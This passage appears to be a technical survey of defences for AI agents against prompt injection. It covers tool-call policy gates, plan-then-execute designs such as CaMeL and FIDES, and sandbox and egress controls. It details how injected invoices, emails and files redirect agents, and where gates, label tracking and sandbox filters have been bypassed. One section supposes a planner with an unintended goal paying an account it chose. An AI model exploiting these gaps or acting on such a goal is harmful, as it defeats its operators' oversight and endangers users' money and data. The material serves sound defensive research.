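The count of zero forbidden calls follows from the design, because the same policy blocks calls and defines which ones are forbidden. Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard's decisions match the formal meaning of its policy for every possible history. The proof assumes that every call passes through LeanGuard and that the facts it relies on are accurate, and it cannot establish that the Lean rules include everything in the original prose policy.

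A language model judged the conversations against the prose policy and flagged 9.7% of those run without LeanGuard and 6.5% of those run with LeanGuard and feedback. An audit of the conversations flagged despite LeanGuard found mistakes by the judge, but also requirements missing from the Lean policy and incorrect records of customers' consent.

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. Their gate, NOMOS, reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke those rules from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses that the gate's rules didn't cover. If both sets of rules omit a clause, the gate doesn't block violations of it and the measurement doesn't count them.

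A check on tool calls also does not cover the model's replies. DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, includes some attacks whose harm is in the reply itself. Sankar and colleagues found that, in customer service and travel, these attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of cases with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

### What a rule can refer to

Frameworks differ in the information that their rules can use. The examples in the last column are illustrations for the payments assistant:

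| Framework | What its rules refer to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | The text and flow of a conversation | Decline questions about other people's accounts |
| AgentSpec | A triggering event and conditions on it | When the assistant proposes a transfer, stop it if the amount exceeds 100 |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | Allow transfers only to listed accounts |
| LeanGuard | Current records and the order of earlier events | Require a confirmation of this exact payment |
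| FORGE | Earlier events and the origin of data | Block a transfer influenced by an untrusted document |

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from 2023, lets developers write rules for conversations in a dedicated language. Yu and colleagues distinguish such rules, which govern what an agent says, from a gate on tool calls, which governs what it does. The payments assistant could need both, since one of its rules concerns the contents of emails.

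Progent can have a language model write new rules for each task from the user's request. According to Yu and colleagues, its developers report that hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to zero, and model-written rules reduced it to 1.0%. When Yu and colleagues tested model-written rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model, the rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%.

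Most of the remaining attacks succeeded during two bill-paying tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in a named file. The request didn't contain the account number, so rules derived from the request couldn't specify who should receive the money.

NOMOS handled these tasks with a fixed rule that money may go only to recipients the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. The rule blocked every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked the legitimate payment described in the named file, because the account number appeared only there. The bill-paying program described earlier avoids this conflict by looking up the supplier's account on file, though it can't pay a supplier without one.

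The rule about known recipients has gaps too. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed an injected instruction but sent the money to someone already in the history, which the rule allows. Yu and colleagues also warn that an attacker who could add an entry to the history could make a new account look like a known recipient.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which records how one event may have influenced another. Its rules use Datalog, a database query language that can follow such connections through any number of steps. A rule for the payments assistant might look like this:

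```
Untrusted(e) :- OutsideDocument(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).
Deny(a)      :- Transfer(a), Untrusted(a), not Confirmed(a).
```

The first line marks an outside document as untrusted. The second also marks any event that depends on an untrusted one. The third blocks a marked transfer unless the user has confirmed it. Datalog evaluation always terminates on a finite record, and in FORGE it typically took under a millisecond.

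It is harder to determine which events depend on which. A model's next message could depend on anything in its context, so FORGE links the message to everything there. Once the assistant has read one outside invoice, all its later actions in that conversation carry the mark.

Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure the effects of this caution. A policy that blocks consequential actions whenever the context contains untrusted content reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.6%, but also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 33.2%. With a second policy, which checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its target came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks.

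### What a permitted tool or destination allows

AgentDojo includes a defence in which a model reads the user's request and selects the tools the agent may use. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 3.1% and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 73.4%. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, 11.8% of attacks still succeeded and the agent completed 58.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 79.2%.

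A tool allowlist can't distinguish between two uses of the same tool. An attacker who wants to steal money needs the same transfer function that the assistant needs to pay a bill. If the tool takes the recipient and amount as separate arguments, a gate can at least check them on each call.

Allowlists of network destinations have the same problem. In the Claude Cowork incident, a user's files left through an approved connection to Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but concluded that each entry grants a capability.

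Anthropic's fix kept the destination on the allowlist and added a check of each request's credentials. The check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. Anthropic notes that the standard isolation software worked, but its own custom-built allowlist filter failed.

Similarly, if the payments assistant were allowed to connect to a mail server, it could email any address the server accepts. A gate on the email function can limit the recipients, but only if the assistant has no other way to reach the server.

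A shell that lets an agent run arbitrary commands is much harder to check than a function with a few arguments, because a command's effects may not be clear from its text. LeanGuard blocks tools whose effects it cannot determine. Sistla and colleagues designed Tether, which observes a command's effects before making them permanent, so that an agent can use a shell under more precise rules.

In one example, an agent may upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. A rule based on the command's text would treat both uploads alike. Tether gives each file a confidentiality label and copies the label whenever the agent copies the file. It therefore allows the first upload and blocks the second, and would still block the second if the inventory had first passed through several temporary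 files.

Tether infers what a command did from the requests it makes to the operating system. If a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that data may have passed between them. A broad search that opens a secret file can therefore cause Tether to block later work, even if the agent never uses the file's contents.

On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model. It also blocked 74 (4.7%) of 1,590 harmless runs. Of these, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and 17 involved reading sensitive or secret files.

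Those figures exclude background processes and database operations, which Tether can block but can't yet track in detail. They also exclude harmful changes that break no rule about where data may go, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about content. They also refined their policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks, so results may be worse on new tasks.

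Sistla and colleagues prove seven properties of the policy in Lean, including that data labelled secret never reaches an outside network host. The proofs apply to actions such as "copy" and "upload", and assume that Tether has identified those actions correctly. When the researchers had another agent try to bypass the system, 40% of attempts succeeded against an early version. None succeeded after the researchers fixed the gaps they found.

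### Rules that a model translates from prose

Organisations usually write their policies in prose, and translating a long document into code takes work. LeanGuard's customer-service policies contain 45 rules in 583 lines, which a language model helped draft and people corrected. A careful reviewer can read them all, but LeanGuard's proofs won't reveal a requirement that both the model and the reviewer missed.

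NOMOS automates more of the process. A language model reads each clause five times and chooses from a fixed list of conditions, such as "the user has not confirmed". Ordinary code then checks the proposed rules and keeps those that a majority of the readings support. The process reduced the candidate rules from 79 to 10 for the airline policy and from 53 to 5 for the shop's policy.

The checks found faults in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One clause required the agent to identify each customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer. Other rules referred to information that their tools didn't have. In a separate trial without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

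Code can find these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, but it can't determine whether a working rule means the same as the original sentence. For example, a phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model instead produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, and this rule passed all the structural checks.

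Yu and colleagues caught the overly strict rule by replaying conversations in which an agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. Replaying ordinary work is a good way to find rules that block too much, but it doesn't reveal rules that block too little.

One such rule let an attack succeed. The written policy allowed the agent to create calendar events only with the title and participants the user had requested. The translated rule checked only that the user had asked for some kind of change, so the agent could follow an attacker's instructions to add an event. Another translation of the same policy had produced a stricter rule that would have blocked the attack.

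In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to translate an agent's instructions into rules in Cedar, an authorisation language developed by Amazon Web Services. Cedar's own software checks the syntax, compares the rules with the agent's available tools, and looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect. Other model calls judge whether the rules match the instructions. Like any model used as a judge, they can be wrong, and the formal checks don't establish that the translation is faithful.

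The pipeline translated an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had written code for 23 of those rules. Mondl and colleagues then applied the new rules, along with some adapted from the earlier code, to recorded runs. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the agent's tools. They blocked every such run in the adversarial tests.

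These results measure how much of the policy the rules cover, not whether an agent can work under them. Two of the rules that blocked calls most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before making a change. An agent that received these refusals might have complied and continued, but a replay can't show this. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive rules could lead developers to turn the protection off.

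### Effects on task success

A common objection to narrow permissions is that they make an agent useless. Tests of three of the frameworks suggest that this depends heavily on the task. The table gives success on ordinary tasks, though the models differ, so the frameworks' results are not directly comparable:

| Framework | Tasks | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FORGE | Airline customer service | 74.7% | 81.5% |
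| FORGE | Retail customer service | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| NOMOS | Airline customer service | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS | Retail customer service | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| LeanGuard, with feedback | Airline, retail and telecom customer service | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| FORGE, checking where targets came from | AgentDojo, all tasks | 83.7% | 62.5% |
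| LeanGuard, read-only | DTap | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo workplace messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

A customer service agent that breaks company policy often also fails the task, for example by cancelling a booking the customer isn't entitled to cancel. Blocking the mistake gives the agent a chance to correct it. FORGE's overall gain for the airline came mostly from GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly. LeanGuard's small loss with feedback was not statistically significant, but its larger loss without feedback, from 72.7% to 68.9%, was.

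A rule tends to interfere less with an agent's work when the agent has a permitted way to finish the task. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that needed a supervisor's approval before searching a drug database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved searches in 15 trials. With enforcement, they made none, because they requested approval after each refusal and tried again. They reached the correct conclusion in all 15 trials either way, though each trial took about 13% longer with enforcement.

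LeanGuard's low score on DTap came from a setup that let the agent read data but gave it no way to get approval for changes. In the telecom tasks, which rarely needed changes, task success stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

NOMOS's large loss in workplace messaging has a different cause. Its rules allowed the agent to contact only people and channels the user had named, and to open only web addresses the user had given, but many legitimate tasks required the agent to find these in other messages. Yu and colleagues argue that this kind of rule causes little loss when users name the targets of an action but a large loss when the agent has to discover them, although they haven't tested whether this predicts the loss in new settings.

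On that account, the payments assistant would lose little if it could pay only suppliers the user has named. But a similar rule for email would prevent it from replying to a new supplier whose address it found in an invoice.

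## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

A guardrail checks an action after the model has proposed it, and by then the model may have read an attacker's invoice. In another family of designs, a model chooses the actions from the user's request alone, before the invoice enters the system. The invoice's text can then fill in values but cannot add steps.

### How data redirects a model

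*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scaffold prepares its model's input. The scaffold keeps a list of messages, each with a role such as "system", "user" or "tool", and turns the whole list into a single string before every call to the model. The roles are only markers in that string. Training can make a model favour the user's messages over a tool's output, but that is a learned tendency, and the model still computes its next action from the whole string.

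Tool output is also supposed to influence the agent. If an invoice contains the line "due on Friday", the payments assistant should pay by Friday, but it should ignore the line "the user wants this paid to our new account". Both lines arrive through the same tool and differ only in meaning and origin.

Developers have tried marking untrusted text, filtering it and training models to resist instructions in it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, including one that marks untrusted text.

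The structural answer is to let only trusted input decide the sequence of steps. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property *control-flow integrity*. An agent has it if its tool calls always follow a program that depends only on trusted information, such as the user's instruction and the tool descriptions. A partial program achieves this with steps a person wrote in advance, whereas in this paper a model writes a new program for each request.

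### The two-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two language models and ordinary code. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The code, which Willison calls the controller, passes messages between the models and carries out the actions.

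Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch it. The controller fetches the email, stores its text as `$VAR1`, and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and displays `$VAR2` when the privileged model outputs the command to do so. An instruction hidden in the email can ruin the summary, but that instruction never reaches the privileged model, which is the one that can call tools.

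Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A user might also paste an attacker's text into the request, or read the quarantined model's summary and be persuaded to do something harmful.

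Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a further weakness, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there without deviating from its plan.

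### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) to control the values as well as the steps. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calling the quarantined model to extract information from untrusted text. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a *policy*, a short function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their labels.

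Suppose the user tells the payments assistant, "Pay the bill in Alice's latest email and tell Bob how much it was." The privileged model might write:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Alice")
bill  = quarantined("Find the account and amount due", email, Bill)
transfer(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
send_email(to="Bob", body=join("Paid Alice: ", bill.amount))
```

`Bill` is a fixed format with one field for an account number and one for an amount. As the program runs, the interpreter assigns labels like these:

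| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `"Bob"` | The user's request | Anyone |
| `email` | Alice's email | The user and Alice |
| `bill.account` and `bill.amount` | Alice's email | The user and Alice |
| Body of the message to Bob | The program and Alice's email | The user and Alice |

A sensible policy for `transfer` requires the recipient to come from the user or the bank's records. This account number came from an email, so the interpreter denies the payment or asks the user to approve it. A better program would look up Alice's account on file instead of using `bill.account`, and the policy would then allow the transfer.

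A strict email policy would block the message to Bob because he is not a permitted reader of anything taken from Alice's email, while a looser one would allow it because the user named him.

Suppose a fraudster wrote the email. A hidden instruction to forward the user's contacts has no effect, because the program contains no such step. A false account number fails the policy check, or goes unused if the program looks up the account on file. But if the fraudster raises the amount from 40 to 90, the payment still goes through, because it is under the daily cap of 100.

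Labels also offer a way to enforce the assistant's rule on personal data without the fallible judge it seemed to need. If part of a message is labelled as coming from a medical record, the interpreter can block it without having to recognise the medical detail. But it would still let through personal data from a source that nobody marked as private, and it would block harmless facts from a marked source.

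### Checking the whole program first

A gate that checks one action at a time cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead checks CaMeL's whole program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, which examines every possible path, to test it against rules about order and about what must eventually happen. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries again.

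To keep the number of states finite, the checker assumes that a loop may stop or continue after any round. It can therefore reject a safe program, but it doesn't miss a violation that depends on how many times a loop runs. For the payments assistant, it could show that every path with a payment contains a later call to send a confirmation, but not that the mail server will be working when that call runs.

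### Tasks completed and tokens used

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers who ran the released code got much lower figures. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which used an adapter to run the full benchmark, CaMeL solved 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies. Without the policies, it solved 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with another, but only 18 with either model when the policies were on. Models, adapters and policies vary between these tests, so they don't establish how well a new deployment would perform. But Garby and colleagues' comparison suggests that much of the loss comes from the policies, at least for banking, where tasks often involve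 acting on the contents of a file.

They also sorted the benchmark's 144 task-attack pairs by what the attack needs. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that an ordinary plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains the calls the attacker wants, and only the policies can help. A high overall security score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a system's policies work.

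The design also uses more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) places the two-model pattern and CaMeL among six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The designs differ in how much usefulness they give up to achieve this.

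| Pattern | What the agent gives up | What injected text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from predefined actions and never reads the results | Responding to what an action returns | Nothing, if the text is in a tool's output |
| Plan then execute: the model lists its tool calls before reading anything | Changing the steps after reading | The contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
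| Map-reduce: a separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Reading documents side by side | The answer about its own document |
| Two models | Letting the planner read untrusted text | Values that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code then execute, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program did not anticipate | Values, and which branches of the program run |
| Context minimisation: the scaffold deletes the user's prompt before the model replies | Using the prompt's wording in the reply | The action that the prompt selects |

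The last pattern deals with injections in the user's own prompt, for instance when a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

In the map-reduce example, an agent looks through files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each file and returns only yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by submitting a file that looks like an invoice.

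A restricted format can still leave room for an instruction. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing outside documentation to a bare list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. In a commentary on the paper, Willison (2025) doubts that this limit is short enough, since an inventive attacker might fit a persuasive phrase into a name. He prefers to assume that anyone whose text reaches a model controls everything the model does next.

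### Letting data influence the plan

The assistant cannot fully plan some requests in advance. If the user asks it to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the steps depend on what the emails contain.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time, and labels both the data and the planner's conversation. When values combine, their labels do too. As in FORGE, anything derived from an untrusted value is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. FIDES can enforce two basic policies:

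- A consequential action must depend only on trusted data.
- Data may go only to people whom its label permits to read it.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a name, much as Willison's controller does. The planner can retrieve the text, but doing so makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the first policy then blocks consequential actions. The planner can instead send the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The label records that the answer is yes or no, and a policy may accept it because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

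The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o and no attack. The version of FIDES in these tests could not restrict the format of answers.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
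| Share of tasks whose steps depend on data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Hiding text recovers some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies block little and GPT-4o struggled with the named variables. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies and none with the policies on. However, they knew which fields the benchmark's attacks used and marked those as untrusted, an advantage that a real deployment would not have.

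When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the user can approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count how often users have to do this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES with a planner that knows the policies and can ask the user to *endorse* a piece of text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. But endorsing an email restores its full influence over the planner, so if a user skims ten jobs and misses an eleventh, the planner can act on that one too.

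*Trident* (2026) limits the amount of influence instead. Its planner learns about untrusted data only through answers with a fixed set of possible values, and ordinary code charges the bits in each answer to a budget, β. A second budget, σ, covers signals such as a refused call, which an attacker might be able to trigger. With everything else fixed, the attacker can select among at most

2^(β + σ)

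observable runs of the agent. If the payments assistant's planner learns whether an email contains a bill (1 bit) and which of 64 suppliers sent it (6 bits), and receives no other signals, the attacker can choose among at most 128. The bound doesn't make all 128 harmless, so every call also has to pass a policy that an administrator wrote in advance.

On a benchmark of 45 tasks whose steps depend on untrusted content, Trident completed 54–74% of the tasks under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more than CaMeL, FIDES or Progent. According to *Trident*, no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what an attacker wants when the request is something like "Do what Jane's email says".

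### The premises of the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the user's request is benign. Both CaMeL and FIDES treat the request as trusted, so text that a user pastes from a malicious web page reaches the planner with the user's authority.

The same thing can happen between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, without policies, one to read a database, one to coordinate, and one to send messages. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its instruction to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the entire instruction as coming from its user, including a command that an attacker had left in the database, so the agent sent the data to an outside address. The system lost control-flow integrity even though each agent had kept its own. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. None succeeded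 once the researchers gave agents separate channels for instructions and untrusted data.

The policies and labels also have to be right. According to Willison, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must write and maintain the policies.

Label tracking is easy to get wrong as well. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't update a variable's label when a secret causes the program to leave the variable unchanged, even though the unchanged value then reveals the secret. CaMeL's loop for retrying failed programs also runs outside the label tracking, so each blocked attempt can reveal another bit of information. Their system, LLMbda, has machine-checked proofs that rule out this class of error. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) relies instead on an established compiler. Agents write Scala code, and the compiler's type checker rejects programs that could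 leak classified data.

FIDES is designed to give a weaker guarantee. It restricts direct copying of data, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues argue that a stricter rule would stop an agent from sending almost anything after it reads a secret.

Dongol proposes judging which disclosures count as failures by comparing an agent with a *reference agent* that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent would not also reveal. Suppose an assistant may send the user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection makes it send those times, that doesn't count as a failure, because a genuine request would have obtained them. But it does count as a failure if the injection makes the assistant include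 a password-reset code, which the reference agent would not reveal.

Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if its monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call, and does so no later than the first untrusted read. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on what the monitor does. Under such a monitor, the agent cannot read an invoice and then send an email. The user can restore that ability later, but only by approving the exact message. If the user approves only the use of the email tool, an injected call can use up the approval first.

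### False values and permitted branches

Even when every premise holds, untrusted text can be false, and labels won't reveal the error because they record only where a value came from.

False values do more damage when a program branches on them. Suppose the assistant's plan is to pay a bill if it is overdue and otherwise ask the user. The quarantined model determines whether the bill is overdue from its text, so whoever writes the bill can choose the branch. The attacker cannot add a third branch, but can trigger the payment by making the bill look overdue.

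In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that *branch steering*, in which an attacker manipulates what an agent sees so that it takes the wrong branch of its fixed plan, is a serious problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. For example, a misleading advertisement can make the model that reads the screen report something false, and the agent then follows a permitted path to the wrong website. The planner has to anticipate everything that might appear on the screen, so its programs average about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Policies help little because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. The researchers had a second model verify the first model's reports, but crafted images could mislead that check too. On the OSWorld benchmark, their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading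 models without the defence.

In the extreme case, a program's branches can let untrusted data control what the agent does. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, the planner sometimes wrote a program that read the file and carried out the instructions in it, using a branch for each tool. The program was fixed before it read the file, but the file's author could still choose almost any action. An attack succeeded this way in two runs. O'Connor's question about which states a model's reply can lead to also applies to untrusted data, which in this case could lead to nearly all of them.

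### A planner with the wrong aim

These designs assume that the harmful instruction comes from outside, but the planner itself could write a harmful program, such as one that pays an account it chose itself. This might happen because it misunderstood the request or because training gave it a goal that its developers did not intend.

The interpreter's policies still apply to that program. Garby and colleagues conclude that even a fully compromised planner has no authority beyond what the tools' own checks allow, as long as its program contains no endorsements. But their planner can write endorsements, and nothing stops it from endorsing too freely. *Trident* goes further and treats all of its models as untrusted. A separate model writes the policies for each task without seeing anything the planner proposes, so the planner's proposals cannot influence it to grant wider permissions.

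Separating the plan from the data does not protect against faults that begin in the planner. Labels can even make a faulty program look safe, because Nikolaou and colleagues' checker treats any constant in the program as trusted. If the planner writes an account number directly into the program, a policy that checks only whether the recipient came from a trusted source will accept it. A policy that checks the recipient against a list of approved suppliers will reject it, and the daily cap will limit the loss whoever chose the account. For the payments assistant, then, rules about where a value came from protect mainly against outsiders, while rules about the value itself also constrain the planner.

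Dongol's standard has the same limit. The reference agent runs the same plan, so if the plan sends out a secret, both agents reveal it and comparing them does not expose the problem. His proofs do not cover the planner's correctness.

If a planner must commit to a full program, reviewers can inspect that program before the first action, which they can't do when an agent chooses one step at a time. A code check can find a transfer to an unlisted account, but it can't detect that the user has two suppliers called Alice and meant the other one.

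## Sandboxes: where the boundary runs and who can change it

Gates and interpreters are ordinary programs whose code, records and settings are stored on a computer. If the payments assistant can run its own code on that computer, it may be able to tamper with the gate or bypass it. A sandbox should prevent both, but whether it does depends on what enforces it, who can grant exceptions, and who can change its settings.

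### What enforces the boundary

A program reaches files, the network and other programs by making *system calls*, which are requests to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in what stands between those requests and the host computer's kernel.

The lightest kind of sandbox uses controls built into the kernel. A *system-call filter*, such as Linux's seccomp, blocks certain kinds of request to the kernel, and related controls limit which files a program can open. According to the documentation for gVisor, an open-source sandbox, relying on these controls alone is weak because the sandboxed program still calls the host's kernel, so a bug in any permitted call can expose the whole machine. The filter also has to fit the program, since a strict filter breaks programs that need a broad call, and one loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed.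 This is difficult for coding agents, because nobody knows in advance which tools they will run.

A *container* gives a program its own view of files and processes but normally shares the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the machine.

gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, in between. When a sandboxed program asks for its process number, the Sentry answers from its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. For some other requests the Sentry makes calls of its own to the host, from a short permitted list, but it never passes the program's call straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection, compared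 with 500 to 3,000 for a reply from the model. Reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer.

A *virtual machine* runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A program called a *hypervisor* manages it. An agent that takes over the guest system still has to get past the hypervisor and the code that simulates devices. That code can be more complex than a simple system call, so gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware alone makes a system safer. *MicroVMs* reduce the problem by simulating very few devices. *SideKernel* (2026), a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but argues that a comparison with Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandbox, depends on the threat model.

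None of these layers checks whether outgoing data is harmless, which is the job of egress control. According to Anthropic's documentation, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the name of each destination with a list. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted connections.

Such filters can fail while the rest of the sandbox works. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that allowed data to be sent to destinations the operator had not approved. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but could not rule it out.

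Keeping credentials outside the sandbox limits the damage when a filter fails. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy swaps in the key on requests to approved destinations. A stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere. But if the payments assistant's proxy attaches the bank key to every request to the bank, the assistant can still ask for the wrong payment, so the gate still has to prevent misuse. The protection also covers only the credentials somebody has listed. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that hold keys.

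| Layer | What it restricts | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | The requests a program can make | The host's kernel, and a filter that fits the program |
| Container | The files and processes a program can see | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | Direct contact with the host's kernel | The Sentry, with the host's own controls behind it |
| Virtual machine | Access to the host's kernel and hardware | The hypervisor and the simulated devices |
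| Egress control | Where data can go | A filter with no way around it, and destinations that don't pass data on |
| Credentials outside | Copying of keys | The process that holds the keys, and limits on how it uses them |

### Three products, three boundaries

In May 2026 Anthropic compared the sandboxes around three of its products. The first, claude.ai, is mainly a chat service, but it can also write and run code. That code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and can't touch the user's computer, so the main danger is to Anthropic's own systems and to other customers. The drawback is that Claude has no access to the user's files and no workspace that lasts beyond the session.

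Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and needs its files, command line and network. At launch it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to these permission prompts, a pattern Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Anthropic then added an optional sandbox built from the operating system's controls. Commands in the sandbox can write to the project folder but can't use the network by default. The number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

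Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine because it is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge whether a shell command is safe. Apart from a configuration folder, the machine can access only the folder the user has selected, which the user can make read-only or protect against deletion. The user's credentials stay on the host, and the machine receives a temporary token with narrower rights. Anthropic's general advice is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise.

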